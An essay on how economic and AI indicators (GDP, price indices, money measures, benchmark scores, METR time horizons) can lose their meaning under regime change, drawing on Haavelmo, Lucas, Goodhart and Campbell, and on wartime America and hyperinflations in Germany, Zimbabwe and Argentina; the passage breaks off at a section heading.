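# Which economic and technical indicators stay valid through a transition to transformative AI

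## What an indicator measures and how it can stop measuring it

An indicator is a published number that people use as evidence about something they cannot observe directly. Gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of the final goods and services an economy produces, is used as a proxy for material prosperity, and a score on a standard test is used as a proxy for what an AI system can do. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines the term similarly, as a set of statistics that serves as a proxy for phenomena nobody can measure directly, and adds that people often use it loosely for any social data. An indicator's target quantity is what the observer wants to learn about from the number, such as living standards, AI capability, or the chance of losing control of AI systems.

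An indicator usually moves roughly with its target quantity from year to year, so the gap between them does little harm and readers stop thinking about it. The gap becomes a problem after a regime change, meaning a change in the rules, technology or behaviour that linked the indicator to its target. Anything that has to stay the same for the indicator to keep its meaning is an invariance condition, and a regime change breaks one.

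Transformative AI would probably break several invariance conditions at once. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky used it there, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition concerns effects on society, no test score can settle whether a system meets it. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that it is far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" means in practice. Anyone who wants to know whether such a transition is under way therefore has to rely on indicators just when their invariance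 conditions are most at risk.

### Nominal values, real values and deflators

Many economic indicators depend on converting nominal values into real values. A nominal value is a sum measured at the prices of the time. A real value is that sum adjusted for price changes, so that it reflects quantities of goods and services. The price index used for the adjustment is called the deflator.

Suppose spending in an economy rises from $100 to $121 in a year while the deflator rises by 10%. Dividing 121 by 1.10 gives 110, so measured real output grows by 10%. But if the true rise in prices was 21%, real output did not grow at all, even though the spending figure is correct. An error in the deflator passes almost one for one into measured growth, and you can't detect it from the spending data. The deflator has its own invariance conditions: the goods in the index must stay comparable from one period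 to the next, and people must actually be able to buy at the listed prices.

### Why a stable correlation can break

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo explained the underlying problem in 1944 with the example of a car. Someone drives it on a flat, dry road and measures how its top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle. The resulting curve may be very accurate, and good enough for driving at a chosen speed. But it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it can fail as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo said the curve lacks autonomy, because it holds only while many other relations also hold, some of them temporary. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have far more autonomy, because each describes one part of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the other parts.

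A relation is more autonomous if it holds under more of the structures an economy could plausibly have. A fragile relation can still hold for decades if the change that would break it doesn't occur, so a good track record doesn't show that a relation is autonomous.

Haavelmo also explained why past data seldom show in advance that a relationship will break. A factor that could strongly influence an outcome can leave no trace in the data because it hardly changed over the period they cover. Researchers find that their formula fits well without the factor, so they drop it, along with the part of the theory that would have explained a later break. The ability of machines to do open-ended intellectual work looks like such a factor. It was close to zero for most of the history of national accounts, so the accounts contain little evidence of what happens when it rises.

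Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), supplied a specific mechanism: people change their behaviour when policy changes. His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of inflation to go with low unemployment and high output. In Lucas's model each seller sees the price of their own product and cannot tell how much of a rise reflects local demand and how much reflects general inflation. So sellers make a statistical guess. Write τ² for the variance of relative prices between markets and σ² for the variance of the general price level around what sellers expected. The share of a price surprise that they put down to their own market is then

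θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

and they expand output by β times that share, where β measures how readily they shift work and stocks between periods. If prices drift upwards at an average rate π that everyone has come to expect, total output is

output = trend + θβ × (inflation − π)

While π and the two variances stay constant, an economist who plots output against inflation will find a steady upward slope. A government can't use this relationship to raise output permanently, because once it raises inflation for good, π catches up, the bracket returns to zero and the extra output disappears. The slope itself can also change. If σ² equals τ², θ is one half; if an erratic policy then triples σ², θ falls to one quarter.

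Lucas accepted that the models of the time forecast well a few quarters ahead, with forecasters adjusting the equations whenever errors piled up in one direction. But he argued that this success was no evidence that the same equations would predict well under a different policy. Keynesian economists later disputed how much of the stagflation of the 1970s the critique explains, which is a fair question about its practical importance but doesn't undermine its logic. Similarly, if an AI indicator tracked its target closely last year, that isn't evidence that it will keep doing so once conditions change.

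### When the measure becomes a target

Charles Goodhart came to a similar conclusion after an embarrassment at the Bank of England. He recalls in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) that his work there around 1970 showed a stable relation between the amount of money people held and their incomes and interest rates. The relation seemed to hold for M1, a narrow measure of money, and for £M3, a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used the finding as one argument for ending direct controls on bank credit, which it did in 1971. Banks then competed for deposits by offering better interest rates, so much better that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. Broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the estimated relation for £M3 failed within a couple of years, though the one for M1 continued to hold. Critics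 blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the failure to the change of regime.

Goodhart noticed the same pattern abroad. In most developed countries these relations became unreliable between 1972 and 1974, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen to watch. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper from 1986, cites later work by Andersen that also found targeted measures behaving differently from untargeted ones. In 1975 Goodhart stated his observation as a half-joking law: a statistical pattern that has held so far "will tend to collapse" when the authorities start using it as a means of control.

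Some of this could be regression to the mean. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's own short account, central banks tended to choose the measure with the most stable record so far. Such a record is usually due partly to luck, so some loss of stability was to be expected. But regression to the mean would only bring the chosen measure back towards the average, whereas Goodhart saw it become the worst of the group.

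Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell formulated with public administration in mind, holds that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). One of his examples was the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police force solves. Under pressure to raise it, some forces offered burglars caught in the act lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some they had not committed. These deals ruined the clearance rate as a measure and made some sentencing less just. Campbell also observed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, even though voting had far more elaborate safeguards. He thought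 they were right, because until recently nobody had gained money or power from the census figures.

The three ideas overlap, and writers often confuse them. Lucas's critique applies even when there is no target and nobody cheats. People respond sensibly to a new policy, so an equation that described their old behaviour no longer holds. Goodhart's law applies when an authority uses a statistical regularity to control something. Goodhart said it had no deep theory behind it, but it is broader than Lucas's critique in one respect, since it also covers officials who change their own conduct so that they can announce success. Campbell's law adds that using an indicator this way also damages the activity it is meant to monitor. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997, and it fits Campbell's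 cases at least as well as Goodhart's. Haavelmo's concept of autonomy is the most general. It covers cases where nobody targets the number and technology alone changes what it means, which matters a good deal for AI.

### Five ways to fail, and five questions

Failures of indicators fall roughly into five types. Each suggests a question to put to any number before relying on it.

1. Prices stop carrying information. If a government freezes the price of bread, as wartime governments have done with many goods, and the shops run out, the price index stays flat while bread becomes harder to get. *Can people actually buy at the prices behind the number?*
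2. The unit, or the pace of change, outruns the measurement. When prices double within a month, a monthly sales total adds together banknotes that bought very different amounts. *Does the unit hold steady, and do the readings come faster than the change?*
3. Output goes uncounted, or the weights mislead. A household that gives up a paid encyclopedia for a free website spends less and may well read more. *What does the number leave out, and do its weights fit the present economy?*
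4. The link to the target changes or reverses. A shrinking factory payroll once suggested falling output, but after automation it can accompany record output. *What mechanism connects the number to its target, and would that mechanism survive the change?*
5. The instrument reaches its ceiling, or the thing under measurement responds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit; an AI test on which all the best systems score near the maximum has a similar defect, and the police clearance rate illustrates the response. *Is there room above the current reading, and can anyone or anything under measurement alter it?*

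One event can cause several of these failures. The British reform of 1971 changed the link between £M3 and incomes, partly by giving banks a reason to expand the deposits that £M3 counted.

None of the five need interrupt publication. Anyone who has the data can still apply the formula, but the result is interpretable only while the series' invariance conditions hold, and the formula contains no check on those. Throughout 1973 the Bank of England could add up the deposits in £M3 as accurately as before, but the inference from that total to spending and inflation had gone wrong. Users are alerted when statisticians discontinue a series, but they get no such warning when it continues with the same name, format and number of decimal places.

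### If every indicator can fail

An obvious objection is that every indicator relies on something staying the same, so every indicator will fail a list of questions based on this reasoning. Haavelmo conceded the premise. He wrote that autonomy is relative, since there may be a more basic set of relations beneath any given set, and that finding relations that will last is an art that draws on intuition and factual knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that choosing the cases that score highest on any inexact measure always selects partly for error.

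Invariances differ in how likely they are to hold and how easily anyone can check them. In Lucas's model, he expected β, which depends on tastes and on how well goods keep in storage, to be reasonably stable over time and between economies at a similar level of development. He expected θ to change whenever policy made the general price level more volatile. Someone who knows this can keep the estimate of β and re-estimate θ. A contributor to the discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* said more generally that an underlying parameter may still connect past and future under a new economic regime, even though the old relation between the observed variables has gone.

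Statisticians can sometimes correct for how people respond to being measured. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who builds a scoring formula, such as a lender's credit score, from honest past data and publishes it. Future applicants then inflate their characteristics until the gain from inflating them further no longer covers the cost. If inflating a characteristic by an amount a costs (c/2)a², and the formula gives that characteristic a regression weight β, applicants inflate it by β/c and their scores rise by β²/c. With a weight of 2 and a c of 4, everyone exaggerates by half a unit and gains one point. A statistician who knows c can subtract that point to restore the scores' original meaning, though applicants still bear the cost of exaggerating and no longer gain from it.

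That correction requires knowing c, which may be unknown for a new technology. The reply to the complaint is therefore only as good as our knowledge of mechanisms. But even modest knowledge can help. In 1970 the statistical record gave little reason to trust M1 over £M3, since both relations looked stable. £M3 differed in that it included interest-bearing deposits, which banks could attract by raising their rates once the controls had gone.

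## Checking whether prices still carry information: wartime economies

Between 1942 and 1945 the United States government fixed most prices, rationed many goods, banned the production of others and, at the peak, devoted about two-fifths of national output to the war. The Commerce Department's 1990 estimates show that real gross national product (GNP, which is similar to GDP but counts the output of a country's residents) was 93% higher in 1944 than in 1939, then fell by 19% in 1946, the first full year of peace. Yet consumers bought about 10% more in 1946 than in 1945, and unemployment stayed below 4%. This suggests that GNP no longer measured what it had in 1939, unless the 1946 slump was a very unusual one.

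### What a fixed price does to the arithmetic

National accountants add tanks to loaves of bread by multiplying each quantity by its price and summing the results. This is reasonable in a working market, because a price roughly reflects what buyers would give for one more unit and what it costs to make one. When officials set the price, it may not match either.

Suppose spending rises by 40% while controls hold the official price index to a rise of 10%, but prices have actually risen by 25% once lower quality and illegal surcharges are counted. Official real growth is 27% (1.40/1.10), while true growth is 12% (1.40/1.25). If the controls end the next year and the index catches up, with spending and true prices unchanged, official inflation is 14% and measured real output falls by 12%. The statistics then show a boom followed by an inflationary slump, although the economy actually grew moderately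 and then stayed flat.

The American figures roughly fit this pattern. *The Consumers' Price Index* (Lehman, 1949) gives annual averages in which consumer prices rise by 22% from 1941 to 1945 and by 24% in the next two years, as controls came off. A deflator that Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz corrected for hidden price rises increases by 44% in the first period and only 9% in the second. It covers all net output, not just consumer goods, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in timing is large. The total rise is less uncertain. According to *World War II Inflation, September 1939–August 1948* (Friedman and Schwartz, 1980), the general deflator somewhat less than doubled over those nine years.

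### The dispute over the cost-of-living index

Hidden inflation became a political issue because wages depended on official inflation. Under the "Little Steel" formula of 1942, the National War Labor Board limited general wage increases to 15% above the January 1941 level, which matched the rise in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' cost-of-living index by May 1942. The limit did not change as prices continued to rise.

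In January 1944 two union leaders, George Meany and R. J. Thomas, reported that living costs had risen by at least 43.5% since January 1941, against 23.5% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' cost-of-living index. For food alone, they put the rise at 74.2% against 40.2%, according to Green (1944), a Trotskyist writer who took their side. According to *Isador Lubin*, a chapter of the Bureau's own history, the Bureau replied that there was conclusive evidence that the unions were "absolutely wrong". Meany then accused the government of holding down the index, with the Bureau's help, because it had failed to hold down prices.

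A committee of three economists, Wesley Mitchell, Simon Kuznets and Margaret Reid, estimated that by December 1943 the index was missing 3 to 4 percentage points of hidden price rises, mostly from falling quality. That would make the true increase about 27%, much closer to the Bureau's figure than to the unions'. Evidence from Detroit supports the same conclusion. Union price surveys there had differed substantially from the Bureau's, but the gap largely disappeared when the unions repeated them using the Bureau's methods.

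The unions did have a point about what the index left out. It priced a list of goods for settled families in large cities, so it missed the higher costs faced by a worker who moved to a shipyard town, rented a room and ate in restaurants. Lehman reports that by December 1942 the Bureau had also dropped cars, refrigerators, washing machines and sewing machines from the list because people could no longer buy them. An index of the remaining goods may stay stable even when households can no longer buy a car at the official price. The committee's one explicit recommendation was to rename the index, and in 1945 the name changed from "cost of living" to "consumers' price index".

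Kuznets's work shows how much a measured price rise depends on what the index covers. He signed the report that found a shortfall of 3 to 4 points, yet his own price index for consumer spending in the national accounts rose by 34% from 1939 to 1943, against 24% for the Bureau's. In *National Product, 1939-1943* (Kuznets, 1945), he attributed most of the difference to coverage. He meant his index to reflect migration, lower quality and the costs of people outside the Bureau's group of wage earners. He conceded that his corrections for food and clothing might be too large.

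Later economists revised the estimates upwards, though not to anything like the unions' figure. Hugh Rockoff concluded in 1978 that the consumer index was 4.8% to 7.3% too low in June 1946, just before the controls lapsed, and thought the true error was probably larger. For the deflator of the whole economy, Higgs (1992), in *Wartime Prosperity?*, collected three estimates of the shortfall:

| Shortfall of the official deflator | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | 1946 |
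|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and Rockoff | 2.3% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Friedman and Schwartz | 3.7% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Kuznets | 11.1% | 13.4% | 11.4% | 2.2% |

The estimates differ by a factor of two or more during the war. All three shrink in 1946, as one would expect if controls caused the error.

### How to count a tank

Even a perfect price index would not settle whether a tank belongs in national output. In *Treatment of War Output*, the first part of *National Product in Wartime*, Kuznets (1945) worked through three answers, each of which depends on what one thinks the economy is for.

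If an economy exists to supply consumers, a tank is a capital good that protects future consumption, like a flood barrier, and only net additions to the stock count. Kuznets treated ammunition and soldiers' services as used up within the year and gave durable weapons made during the war a life of ten years. On that basis, $45.7 billion of the $81.3 billion of war output in 1943 counted toward the total. After the war, the stock would wear out faster than the military replaced it, so the entry would turn negative, and war production would add almost nothing to the total over a full cycle of war and peace.

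If an economy's only purpose is to fight a war, weapons count as output, and consumer goods count only where they enlarge the workforce or make it more productive. Kuznets thought this was never literally an economy's only purpose, even under tight wartime control, but he calculated output on that assumption anyway. His remaining option was to recognise two purposes for the duration of the war and count both kinds of goods in full, apart from depreciation on plant.

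Between 1939 and 1943, net national product at current prices grew by 86% under the capital-goods treatment, by 131% when the economy was treated as having two purposes, and nearly sixfold when war was treated as its sole purpose. Kuznets recommended the two-purpose total for studying the war years and the capital-goods treatment for longer periods.

How to count weapons therefore depends on the question being asked. Someone asking in 1942 how much the country could produce for the war needed to count them in full. The economist Diane Coyle, quoted by Econlib (2014), explains that Kuznets's earlier, welfare-minded accounts lost favour because they would have shown the economy shrinking as the government diverted output to the war. The Commerce Department also wanted a total from which planners could subtract war spending to see what remained for consumers. Kuznets accepted that such a total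 was useful for policy, but denied that it measured what the economy contributed to people's ends.

Kuznets then had to value the weapons. No 1939 price existed for a 1943 bomber, and consumers did not choose between weapons and other goods. In *National Product, 1939-1943*, he added up the labour and other resources used to make munitions, valued them at 1939 rates of pay, and made assumptions about how efficiently war plants used them. If war plants in early 1943 were 20% less efficient than comparable industries in 1939, real GNP grew by 49% over that period. If they were 30% more efficient, it grew by 74%. The Commerce Department assumed that munitions prices had not changed and got 75%. Kuznets preferred the lowest figure because war plants used workers and materials lavishly, but he called the choice largely a matter of judgment.

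### Higgs and his critics

Higgs used these doubts to dispute the belief that the war brought prosperity. He compared the official series with two that Kuznets produced later, and with one of his own, GNP*, that leaves out all military spending. Kuznets's revised series corrects for overpriced munitions and omits soldiers' pay and keep. Kuznets's other series, "Variant III", counts military spending only when it adds to the stock of durable equipment and buildings.

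| Real GNP (1939 = 100) | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | 1946 | 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 1990 | 126.9 | 178.1 | 192.7 | 189.1 | 153.1 | 154.7 |
| Kuznets, revised | 121.8 | 132.5 | 135.8 | 139.4 | 151.0 | 155.5 |
| Kuznets, Variant III | 121.7 | 117.6 | 122.1 | 125.6 | 146.5 | 153.1 |
| GNP* | 119.4 | 102.2 | 105.4 | 114.3 | 144.8 | 152.3 |

The four series lie within eight points of one another in 1941 and within four in 1948, but in 1944 they range from 105 to 193. Only the official series shows the 1946 slump. The definitions hardly mattered while the state bought little and markets set most prices, which is probably why few people worried about them beforehand.

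Higgs used consumption to measure living standards. In official figures, real consumption per person was roughly flat from 1941 to 1944. Using Friedman and Schwartz's deflator, he found that it fell by about 6%, then jumped by 18% in 1946. People also worked longer for what they consumed. The average manufacturing week rose from 38.1 hours in 1940 to 45.2 in 1944, and the rate of disabling injuries rose by more than 30% between 1940 and 1943.

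Works such as *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* still give the conventional account, in which inflation-adjusted consumption rose every year from 1942. That claim depends on the official deflator being accurate. The historian Harold Vatter raised a better objection to Higgs, pointing out that the civilian population fell by nearly five million between 1941 and 1944. Dividing consumption by the number of civilians alone roughly cancels the fall that Higgs found, even with his deflator. Higgs replied that it was unsettling to credit civilians with a gain that came from forcing millions of men into uniform. That is a fair ethical point, but the decline he found still depends on including the armed forces in the population.

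GNP* also removes too much, as Higgs conceded, because some military plant went on to make civilian goods. He thought the right answer lay between GNP* and Variant III. In *Wartime Socialization of Investment* (Higgs, 2004), he argued that most of the $99.4 billion of net government investment in 1942–45 had little value beyond winning the war. Field supports him on the lasting effects, finding that manufacturing productivity declined between 1941 and 1948 and that the wartime mix of products and prices never recurred.

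Higgs's most radical argument is that no meaningful estimate of real national product is possible once officials replace market prices. If this is right, his own series for those years are as meaningless as the official one, because they also rest on controlled consumer prices.

The return to peace offers a partial test. Consumption and investment rose sharply when war orders stopped, according to a later survey on VoxEU, although many Keynesians had expected income and private spending to fall. In 1946, according to the Independent Institute, total GDP fell by 20.6% while private GDP rose by 29.5%. Wartime savings help to explain the surge, but it is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. The evidence fits a huge wartime rise in the capacity to make weapons, with civilian living standards at best about level with 1941. Higgs himself thought civilians were probably better off than in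 the 1930s.

### Unemployment under conscription

The unemployment rate fell from 14.6% in 1940 to 1.2% in 1944. The rate isn't calculated from prices, but its meaning changed too. Higgs points out that the number of unemployed fell by 7.45 million while the armed forces grew by 10.87 million, and that 10 million of the 16 million people who served during the war were conscripts. Planners could still use the rate to see that few idle workers remained, but they could no longer infer from it that people had found jobs they wanted, making things consumers wanted.

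His substitute was the share of the whole labour force that was unemployed, in uniform or working for the military and its suppliers. This rose from 17.6% in 1940 to over 40% in 1943–45, then fell to 11.5% in 1946. But Rockoff (1995) argues in *From Plowshares to Swords* that putting idle resources to work was important in the build-up before America entered the war and relatively unimportant afterwards, so there is more reason to read the early fall in unemployment in the usual way, as a sign of idle workers finding jobs.

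### Prices that governments held down directly

During the Second World War, Britain's official cost-of-living index still used weights from working-class budgets collected before the First World War, when food took a larger share of spending. The government subsidised foods that counted heavily in the index, partly to restrain wage claims. Suppose food has a weight of 60% in an index but makes up 40% of what households now spend. A subsidy that cuts food prices by 10% lowers the index by 6% but the actual cost of living by only 4%. Households did pay the lower prices, so the index was not falsified, but it had become a policy target, as in Goodhart's law. Lehman notes that officials also compared the American index with the British and Canadian ones to judge how well each country controlled prices. Such a comparison would make price control look more effective in countries that subsidised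 heavily weighted goods.

From 1942 to 1951 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, capped yields on government debt by standing ready to buy the bonds. Lenders normally want a higher yield when they expect inflation, so the low yields of 1946 would normally have suggested that they expected fairly stable prices. Consumer prices then rose by 14% between 1946 and 1947. A yield at its cap shows only that private lenders would have asked for at least that much. The amount of debt the central bank has to buy to defend the cap is then a better guide to the upward pressure on yields.

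### Signs of trouble, and what investigators used instead

Queues and ration coupons are the clearest warning that prices are carrying less information, because buyers then need time or coupons as well as money. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics responded to this problem in wartime by testing whether customers paid the prices that shops reported, and by surveying what 1,300 city families spent, as *Isador Lubin* describes.

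Falling quality is harder to see. Kuznets checked for hidden price rises by comparing deflated spending on food and clothing with the physical output of those goods for civilians. If deflated spending grows faster than physical output, the price index is probably too low. He could do this only where someone had counted the goods, and he had to use the official prices unadjusted for most other categories.

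When one buyer dominates, as the government did for munitions, prices depend on its contracts and regulations. Higgs instead used share prices, which the government had not fixed. Standard & Poor's index fell by 28% from 1939 to 1942 while profits rose, then gained 37% between 1944 and 1946 while profits fell. He took this to mean that investors expected more from peace than from a war economy, though fear of losing the war could also explain much of the early decline.

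Counts of equipment were the best evidence of military capacity. American factories produced 297,000 aircraft and 86,338 tanks between mid-1940 and mid-1945. These figures show an enormous effort without needing a deflator, but they count a 1940 aircraft and a very different 1945 aircraft as the same, and adding aircraft to tanks still requires prices.

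## Checking the unit and the speed of measurement: hyperinflation

Wartime controls distorted individual prices, but a dollar still bought roughly as much in December as it had in January, which isn't true in a hyperinflation. Economists usually follow Phillip Cagan, who in 1956 set the threshold for hyperinflation at a price rise of 50% a month. That compounds to about 12,875% a year (1.5¹² ≈ 129.7). Something that costs $1 on 1 January costs about $130 a year later, as Econlib notes.

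If a firm sells the same quantity every month while its prices rise at exactly this rate, January sales of 1 million grow to 1.5 million in February and 86.5 million in December. Although the firm's bookkeeping is accurate, December accounts for 34% of the year's total of 257.5 million, the last three months for 71% and January for 0.4%.

Dividing the total by the year's average price level gives the right answer here only because the quantities never changed. Suppose two firms each sell 18 units in the year at the same prices. One sells 1 unit a month through June and 2 a month afterwards, and the other does the reverse. Dividing each firm's revenue by the average price makes the first appear to have sold 23 units and the second 13.

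### Revaluing before adding up

Peter Hill set out the standard repair in 1996, in a manual for national accountants, the OECD's *Inflation Accounting*. High inflation, he warned, seriously distorts accounts at constant prices as well as those at current prices unless accountants make special adjustments. His remedy is to change the order of the operations. The accountant first restates each transaction at the general price level of one chosen date, and only then adds up:

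restated value = money value × (price index on the chosen date / price index on the day of the transaction)

At January's price level, the firm with steady sales sells 1 million each month and 12 million over the year. The two seasonal firms have equal totals, as they should.

Hill's method deflates everything by one general price index, which preserves changes in relative prices. Constant-price accounts remove those changes because they deflate each good by its own price to measure quantities. If the price of bread rises by 60% in a month when prices in general rise by 50%, Hill's method shows the baker's real income per loaf rising by 6.7%.

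The method also removes profits that come only from rising prices. A shop that buys flour for 100 and sells it a month later for 150 records a profit of 50, but it needs all 150 to replace the flour. Ordinary accounts overstate interest in the same way. If a borrower repays 155 on a one-month loan of 100, ordinary accounts record 55 of interest. With prices up 50% over the month, the repayment is worth 103.3 at the price level on the day of the loan, so the real interest is 3.3.

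All of this requires a credible price index for every month, and in the worst periods for every week or day. Germany's statisticians struggled to produce one in time, Zimbabwe's stopped producing one, and Argentina's government distorted its index.

### Germany: a faster index and a borrowed unit

German prices rose about ten-billionfold between August 1922 and November 1923, according to Econlib. The Reich Statistical Office (Statistisches Reichsamt) had published a monthly cost-of-living index since February 1920. The International Labour Office's *The Workers Standard of Life in Countries with Depreciated Currency* (1925) describes how the Statistical Office tried to keep up with rising prices. Local offices collected prices in more than 600 towns, but the Statistical Office at first based the national figure on just 39 of them to publish sooner. From March 1922 it recorded prices twice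 a month, and later four times. Weekly figures began in April 1923 but came out late. In September, under pressure from labour organisations, the Statistical Office started publishing an index of Monday's prices on Wednesday evening.

Even that was barely enough, because the cost of living rose 244-fold between the September and October averages. Late in 1923 it rose more in one week than it had in a whole month earlier in the year.

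The International Labour Office concluded that the difficulty of adjusting wages quickly enough did more than anything else to reduce workers' real income. Wage agreements commonly ran for a year or more before the war, for one to three months by early 1922, and rarely for more than two weeks by mid-1923.

Businesses avoided the need for the index by giving up the mark as their unit of account. They kept accounts in a stable currency, usually the dollar, and converted to marks at the day's exchange rate when someone paid. The practice spread from foreign trade to wholesalers and then to shops. By May 1923 the Office had made a similar change, giving the value of imports and exports in gold marks in its journal, *Wirtschaft und Statistik* (Statistisches Reichsamt, 1923).

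Converting prices into gold or dollars removed most of the distortion, but a good deal remained. *Zahlen zur Geldentwertung in Deutschland 1914 bis 1923* (Statistisches Reichsamt, 1925) prints paper-mark series beside gold series converted at the Berlin dollar rate. Measured in gold, the cost of living was 26% of its pre-war level in January 1923 and 126% in November. A fixed dollar income spent in Germany therefore bought only about a fifth as much in November as in January, although American wholesale prices hardly moved in those months. A fivefold error is small compared with the more than 500-million-fold rise in the paper-mark index, but it would ruin any estimate of living standards.

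### Zimbabwe: inflation inferred from a share price

Zimbabwe passed Cagan's threshold in March 2007. Its central bank more than doubled its staff during the inflation, yet, as Hanke complained, even standard statistics arrived months late, if at all. The last official inflation figure of 2008 was for July, when prices rose 2,600% in that month, and the bank did not release it until October.

Hanke and Kwok (2009), in *On the Measurement of Zimbabwe's Hyperinflation*, filled the gap by estimating inflation from an exchange rate. They relied on purchasing power parity, the principle that the exchange rate between two currencies moves in line with the ratio of the two countries' price levels. The official exchange rate was unusable, so they derived a market rate from the share prices of Old Mutual, an insurance company that traded in both Harare and London. Hanke explains the steps in the Cato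 Institute's *Zimbabwe Inflates Again*. If a share costs 300 million Zimbabwe dollars in Harare and £1 in London, the implied rate is 300 million to the pound. If £1 buys US$1.50, that makes 200 million to the US dollar. If the Harare price then rises a hundredfold in a month and nothing else changes, estimated monthly inflation is 9,900%.

On this basis, estimated monthly inflation was 12,400% in September 2008 and 690 million percent in October. By 14 November it had reached 79.6 billion percent, with prices doubling every 24.7 hours. Around then, people refused to accept the currency, and the hyperinflation ended.

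Varma, in *Estimating the Zimbabwe hyperinflation*, was at first sceptical of the method because it assumes that the ratio of share prices gives the true exchange rate and that the fall of the currency matches the rise in prices. Other researchers do treat the ratio as a market exchange rate, as Miller and Ndhlela (2019) do for 1999 to 2008 in *Money Demand and Seignorage Maximization before the End of the Zimbabwean Dollar*. But people desperate to get out of cash could have bid up the Harare share beyond what the exchange rate justified, which would make inflation look higher than it was.

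German records allow a rough test of the second assumption, since the Statistisches Reichsamt gives both the dollar rate and the cost of living for each month of 1923. In October the two nearly matched, with the dollar up 256-fold and the cost of living 244-fold. In November the dollar rose 87-fold and the cost of living 180-fold. In March the dollar fell by 24% while the cost of living rose by 8%, so the exchange rate would have wrongly indicated falling prices. Holtfrerich (2023) finds that German wholesale prices usually followed the exchange rate a month later, which would explain some of these discrepancies. The exchange rate seems to give the right order of magnitude but is unreliable for any single month. The third digit of Zimbabwe's 79.6 billion percent therefore means little, but the country's place behind Hungary in the historical ranking looks fairly safe, because the next case,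 Yugoslavia, peaked at 313 million percent.

The best-known rival figure is the International Monetary Fund's 500 billion percent. In the Cato Institute's *Zimbabwe's Hyperinflation*, Hanke rejects it in favour of 89 sextillion percent, his annual rate for mid-November, which is more than 100 billion times as large. But Hanke and Kwok's annual rate for September is 471 billion percent, very close to the Fund's figure. A difference of six or seven weeks in the date could explain much of the disagreement.

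### Argentina: prices collected from outside

Argentina's inflation was far milder, and the currency unit remained usable for ordinary accounting, but the consumer price index became unreliable. In January 2007 the government took control of the national statistics institute and dismissed the people responsible for the index. The official figures stayed distorted until 2015.

Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, built a replacement price index that the government could not interfere with. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software made a daily record of every price on the website of the country's largest supermarket. He averaged the price changes within each category, combined the categories using official weights, and compared the result with the official index for the same kinds of goods. Online prices rose by an average of 20.14% a year, while the official index rose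 by 8.38%.

This is persuasive because he tried the same method in four other countries and got results close to official inflation. In Chile it gave 3.00% a year against an official 3.19%, and in Venezuela 27.43% against 29.38%. The estimates for Brazil and Colombia also closely matched the official figures over the whole period. In Argentina, the gap also appeared in data from a second supermarket, a basket of 45 basic foods, and goods under price control.

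The official series still rose and fell at the right times, so anyone who checked only whether it moved with other evidence would have missed the error. Cavallo could closely reproduce the series by taking a third of the online inflation rate, so he suspected that officials had altered the final total and left the individual prices alone. The error also spread to other statistics. Recalculating with online prices raises the poverty rate from 9.9% to 25.9% and lowers real GDP growth in the year to March 2011 to about 0.5%. Cavallo says the GDP figure is only an approximation, because online prices don't give a direct estimate of GDP.

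### What a late reading costs

Even an accurate index describes the past. If a quantity doubles every d days and a reading is L days old, the quantity has since grown by a factor of

2^(L/d)

In October 1923, German prices doubled about every 3.8 days. By the time Monday's index came out on Wednesday evening, prices had risen by a factor of 1.4. People had to use that index until the following Wednesday, when it was nine days old and prices were five times the level it recorded. L therefore has to include the wait for the next release as well as the delay in publishing.

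A quarterly average describes roughly the middle of its quarter. If it is published a month after the quarter ends, it is already two and a half months old, and it is five and a half months old just before the next one is published. This lag hardly matters for GDP, but it does for some measures of AI. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that the length of task the best models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

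| Quantity | Doubling time | Age of reading | Growth since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growing 2% a year | 35 years | 5.5 months | 1.01 times |
| Argentine online prices | 3.8 years | 5.5 months | 1.09 times |
| METR's time horizon | 131 days | 5.5 months | 2.4 times |
| Prices at Cagan's threshold | 1.7 months | 5.5 months | 9.3 times |
| German prices, October 1923 | 3.8 days | 9 days | 5.2 times |

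The doubling time is an estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the METR trend, which implies growth by a factor of 2.1 to 3.0 over five and a half months.

A reader can update an old figure by multiplying it by 2^(L/d), provided growth has continued at the same rate. German traders did much the same in the autumn of 1923, when they began to set prices by what they expected to pay for new stock a few days later. In November retail prices overtook wholesale prices. Then the government introduced a stable currency, and prices fell. Extrapolation fails at turning points, which are often what the reader most wants to know about. Measuring more often is safer, even if it means covering less, as with the 39 German towns.

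### Where the analogy stops

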